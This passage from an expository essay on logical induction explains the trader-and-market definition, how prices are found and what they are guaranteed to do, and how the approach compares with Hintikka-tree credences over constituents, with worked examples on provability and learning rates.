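- **A list of theorems.** The list grows every day. On day n it could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters, for example.
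- **Traders.** A trader is a program that places orders each day, depending on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n.

The definition values shares using *worlds*, because many sentences never appear on the list and neither do their negations. A world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". On day n, the plausible values of a trader's holdings are their values in the worlds where the theorems listed so far are true. A trader *exploits* the market if its plausible values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

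Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 by then. From that day on, each share is certainly worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the list contains "φ or ψ" but will never contain φ or ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. At least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the worlds are needed. If shares paid only on proof, their prices would reflect provability, and the prices of a sentence and its negation would not have to add up to $1.

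These worlds are much cruder than constituents, because they treat a quantified sentence as a single unit. "Something has something above it" and "something has something below it" are two different units, and some worlds make one true and the other false until the list proves them equivalent. The same goes for ∃x Px and ∃y Py, which always have equal credence in a Hintikka tree. Facts about quantifiers can affect the market only through the list of theorems or through traders who have spotted a pattern in it.

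### Finding the prices

It is not obvious that such prices exist, because they must account for traders' orders, which depend on the prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above makes money at every price. *Logical Induction* rules out this strategy by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then place no order at some price in between.

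The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. List all the efficiently computable traders, and bring more of them into the market each day.
2. Give each trader a budget that limits its total losses, and combine all their orders into those of one "supertrader".
3. Search for prices at which the supertrader's orders today would gain almost nothing in any world. Continuity guarantees that there are some.

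The permitted gain shrinks every day, so the supertrader's total gain stays below a fixed amount. If some trader could exploit the market, the supertrader would profit without limit from that trader's share of its orders, which is impossible.

An example with one sentence and two traders shows how prices come to reflect traders' past success. At price p, the first trader orders 3(0.8 − p) shares and the second orders 0.4 − p, where a negative number means a sale. The orders cancel at p = 0.7, where the first trader buys 0.3 shares from the second. If the sentence proves to be a theorem, the buyer gains 9 cents and the seller loses 9 cents. The buyer can then risk more within its budget and the seller less, so the buyer may have more influence on later prices.

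### What the prices are guaranteed to do

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could gain at least 20 cents a round forever by buying low and selling high. For the same reason, a troll who chooses the order of the theorems cannot keep the prices swinging.

Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent. Any sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If the theory is pure logic, the limiting prices of constituents therefore satisfy both conditions on a Hintikka tree and are 0 for exactly the inconsistent constituents. Demski's random theories and the limit of local redistribution have these properties too. The limits can divide credence differently among consistent possibilities, but the differences before the limit matter more, because that is when people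 need to use the credences.

The main result about finite times is that if an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. To see why, suppose the price kept falling below 90 cents. A trader could buy a share of the current sentence, wait for its proof, and repeat. Each completed bet would gain at least 10 cents and the trader would never have more than 90 cents at risk, so it would exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start believing the next ones before he can check them.

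Similarly, if all the sentences φₙ are refutable, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 0. This applies to the difficulty of telling which constituents are consistent. For an efficiently listed sequence of consistent constituents, a computable function f, and a theory that can represent computations, it is false that expanding the n-th constituent by f(n) levels will refute it. A finite calculation refutes this claim, so its price tends to 0.

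When a sequence of sentences has no usable pattern, their prices approach the frequency with which they are true. If the digits of pi look random to every efficient trader, the price on day n of "the n-th digit of pi is a 7" tends to 10%. The same argument supports a credence of about one half that a remote digit is odd. A reasoner using a Hintikka tree has to choose equal weights to get one half.

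### One pattern in the market and in the tree

Suppose a program takes a number n, runs for 2^n steps and always prints an even number. Let φₙ be "the program prints an even number on input n". These sentences are easy to list, but suppose the only way to prove φₙ is to write out the run, so that its proof joins the list of theorems around day 2^n. On day 1,000,000 the list contains proofs of φ₁ to φ₁₉. The market already has a price for φ₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, whose proof will not be listed until about day 2^1,000,000. The theorem guarantees that the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1 as n grows.

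Suppose a reasoner with a Hintikka tree accepts T, a finite set of axioms strong enough for each calculation, and has refuted "T and not φₙ" for each n from 1 to 19. Its credence in φ₂₀ given T depends on the original weights and sometimes on the revision rule. The table shows three simplified trees that branch on φ₁ first, then φ₂, and so on.

| Original weights, given T | φ₂₀ before any proof | After 19 proofs, local redistribution | After 19 proofs, global conditioning |
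|---|---|---|---|
| Each output has an independent chance of 1/2 of being even | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half the weight on "every output is even", the rest divided as in the first row | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.999999 |
| After k even outputs and no odd ones, the next is even with chance (k + 1)/(k + 2) | 1/2 | 20/21 | 20/21 |

With independent weights, finding that the first 19 outputs are even doesn't change the probability that the twentieth is even. Refuting the sentence that an output is odd moves its weight to the branch where that output is even, and that branch also splits its weight equally between even and odd for each later output.

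The weights in the last row follow Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, so the reasoner has decided in advance that a run of even outputs makes the next one more likely to be even. Each refutation leaves it in a branch where it has seen a longer run.

The middle row is less expected. This reasoner considers the hypothesis that every output is even, but under local redistribution its credence in the hypothesis stays at 1/2 after the 19 proofs. The tree of possibilities splits on the hypothesis before it splits on the individual outputs, so when the reasoner rules out an odd output, the lost weight stays among the possibilities in which the hypothesis is false. Global conditioning spreads that weight over all the remaining possibilities, including those in which the hypothesis is true, and so raises the credence to more than 0.99999.

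Actual constituents are probably arranged in this unhelpful way. A generalisation has a fixed depth. Each depth allows only finitely many different descriptions, so in a language without names, describing ever larger inputs takes ever more depth. Most of the instances therefore lie deeper in the tree than the generalisation. Local redistribution prevents endless swings in the credences assigned to shallow sentences, and for the same reason it prevents deeper evidence from changing those credences.

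With random theories, proving instances of a generalisation raises its credence only up to a limit. Suppose the theory already contains T, and the remaining sentences that can come up are "every output is even", its negation, and the 19 claims that output 1 is odd, output 2 is odd, and so on, all equally likely. Before any output is proved even, the generalisation enters the theory only if it comes up before the other 20 sentences, so its credence is 1/21. After all 19 outputs are proved even, the process rejects every claim that one is odd, and the credence rises to 1/2. Further instances can't raise it, because only the negation can still keep the generalisation out. Demski also expects the credence in a generalisation to rise with its known instances, but says that it does not approach 1 as they accumulate.

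If the generalisation is true but unprovable, its market price does not tend to 1 either, although the price of the next instance does.

The more important difference is that the market does not have to be designed around this sequence. A tree with Laplace's weights learns about one program's outputs because its designer arranged the weights around them. The market's guarantee covers every sequence of theorems that an efficient program can list, because each one has a trader ready to profit from it. A designer could try to build many such sequences into a tree's weights, but would then have to decide how to weigh them against one another. The market does this through the traders' gains and losses.

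### How long the learning takes

None of these guarantees comes with a useful deadline. One reason is that the trader in the proof waits for each bet to pay before placing the next, and a bet on φₙ doesn't pay until day 2^n. A share bought on day 1 pays on day 2, and the next four bets pay on days 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536. Other traders can keep several smaller bets open at once, so the market may learn faster, but long proofs still delay the gains that would give a good trader more influence.

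The definition of a logical inductor also puts no constraint on any particular day. A logical inductor remains one if its prices for the first trillion days are replaced with arbitrary ones, even if it then prices "1 + 1 = 2" at zero on all those days. A trader can win only a limited amount in that time. If it could make unlimited profits afterwards, an efficient trader with the altered prices written into its program could make the same later trades against the original market and exploit it. The published algorithm produces definite prices for each day, but *Logical Induction* acknowledges that its convergence bounds are poor and calls the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also cannot concentrate its effort on the questions that matter for a decision.

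Better bounds exist for the related problem of predicting a sequence of bits. Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor averages over all programs that could be producing the sequence, giving more weight to shorter ones. Its error at each step is one minus the probability it gives the correct next bit. If the shortest program that produces the sequence has k bits, these errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For k = 100, this is about 69 plus the constant, however long the sequence is.

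The market's task is more like predicting a sequence in which only some bits follow a rule, such as one where every second bit copies the bit before it. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) proves bounds for this case, but they grow exponentially with k, and it is unknown whether polynomial bounds hold. Solomonoff's predictor is also not computable, so these bounds do not apply to a reasoner that must compute its credences.

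In June 2026, Mercier and colleagues still found no fully satisfying framework for computable priors over languages that contain arithmetic. They considered restricting the prior to a fragment of arithmetic but rejected this as too severe, because the prior could then be computable only for sentences whose quantifiers all have a stated bound, such as "for every x below 100".

### What the tree provides at each stage

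A reasoner with a Hintikka tree can list the possibilities it still takes seriously at its current depth and explain why it dropped each of the others. At every stage, the credences it assigns to a sentence and to that sentence's negation add up to 1. In contrast, the published market algorithm gives only finitely many sentences a price above 0 on any day, so a sentence and its negation can both have price 0 until the algorithm reaches them.

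The tree also protects a reasoner better against bookmakers at a given moment. As we saw, a bookmaker who has refuted no more constituents than the reasoner cannot guarantee a profit. A logical inductor rules out only unlimited profits, so an efficient trader may win any finite amount before the prices improve. Under local redistribution, the user of a tree also knows that the limiting weight of a surviving constituent is either 0 or at least its present weight. A logical inductor's current price for a sentence does not restrict its limiting price in a comparable way.

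These advantages depend on listing the constituents explicitly, so they are as far from practical use as the market is.

One could try to combine the two approaches. Constituents are sentences, so a logical inductor also sets prices for them. On a given day, the prices of a constituent's children need not add up to its own price, but the reasoner can divide each parent's weight among its children in proportion to their prices, as Huang does with scores. (If all the children have price 0, it can divide the weight equally.) The result is a Hintikka tree every day, and its weights converge to the market's limiting prices. This tree would benefit from any patterns the traders find. But a constituent could lose weight without being refuted, so the reasoner could no longer infer anything about a constituent's limiting weight from its present weight.
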